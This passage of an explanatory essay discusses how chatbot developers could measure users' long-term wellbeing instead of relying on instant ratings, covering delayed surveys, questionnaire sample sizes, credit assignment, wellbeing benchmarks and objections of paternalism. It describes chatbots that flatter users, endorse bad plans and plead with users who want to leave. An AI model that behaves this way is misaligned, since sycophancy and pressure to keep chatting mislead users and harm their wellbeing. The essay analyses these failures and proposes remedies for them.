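The simplest proposal is to wait before asking users to judge a conversation. A company could ask Nadia a week later whether she was glad she had cancelled dinner. Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring regret, clarity and progress towards the user's own goals, and judging the course of many conversations instead of single replies. Asking people after they have had time to reflect would catch much of the sycophancy that thumbs-up ratings reward, because users like the candle-seller will know more by then.

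Asking users whether they are glad they had a conversation would miss some harms. A user may be glad she stayed in one evening to talk to a socialbot and still be worse off after a month of such evenings. Someone who has grown attached to a companion bot may sincerely defend it even if it is bad for them. Judging by the Alexa Prize, only a minority of users would answer the question at all.

Psychologists already have tested questionnaires for loneliness, life satisfaction and sense of purpose, and a company could give them to volunteers every few months. The difficulty is that effects are small and lives are full of other things. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two versions of a chatbot, an experimenter needs roughly

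```
n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / d)²
```

people using each version. For an effect of 0.05, the most that Kirk and colleagues' interval for emotional health allows, that is about 6,300 people per version. Measuring everyone at the start as well reduces the number, but it stays in the thousands. A university laboratory would struggle to follow so many people for a year. A company with hundreds of millions of users would not, so the expense is a weaker excuse for the companies than for anyone else.

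Training on such results is harder than measuring them. If Nadia is lonelier in March, no one can tell which of her thousand conversations since the autumn was responsible, so developers learn almost nothing about which replies to encourage. Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem. It is the main reason developers fall back on ratings, which are available immediately and apply to a particular reply.

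A wellbeing benchmark, which scores a model's replies in a fixed set of test conversations by how well they serve the user, avoids the wait. It can check whether a model endorses a bad plan or pleads with a user who wants to leave, and OpenAI added similar tests for sycophancy after withdrawing its update. But a benchmark scores text, and whoever writes the scoring rules has to assume which replies do people good. Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to treat the model as an intervention, like a drug, and to measure the people who use it. They also discuss having a program estimate users' states from what they write, which could reveal a decline over months that no single conversation shows, but they warn that such estimates can be badly biased. Continuously assessing users' mental health would also be a form of surveillance that many users would not agree to.

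### Who decides what is good for the user?

Critics could call all these remedies paternalistic. Adults are free to watch bad television and keep friends their relatives dislike, and nobody requires novels to improve their readers' scores on a wellbeing questionnaire. If a woman enjoys talking to a chatbot every evening, a company that decides she should spend that time with other people is replacing her idea of a good life with its own. Philosophers also disagree about what wellbeing is. Some identify it with pleasure and satisfaction, others with developing one's abilities or living well among other people, so a socialbot could score high on one account and low on another.

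Anderson and colleagues try to meet the objection by making the change optional. They propose that companies offer at least one mode built for long-term wellbeing, in which users choose a "concierge" that does as it is told, a "collaborator" that thinks along with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. The coach must give its reasons, and the user can overrule it. This answers the objection for people who choose the mode, but it does not help those who leave the settings alone, who probably include many of those most inclined to prefer flattery.

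The objection also has less force against measuring wellbeing than against preaching it. A company can find out that one version of its product makes people lonelier and withdraw it without the chatbot telling anyone how to live. It can also stop its characters from begging users to stay without settling what a good life is. The present arrangement isn't neutral either, because a model trained on approval already pushes people in whatever direction they were leaning.

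Respecting Nadia's choices doesn't require agreeing with them. On Thursday the bot could have mentioned that on Monday she had seemed pleased about the dinner, asked whether she was tired or just nervous, and then helped her cancel if she still wanted to. She might have rated that conversation four stars instead of five.
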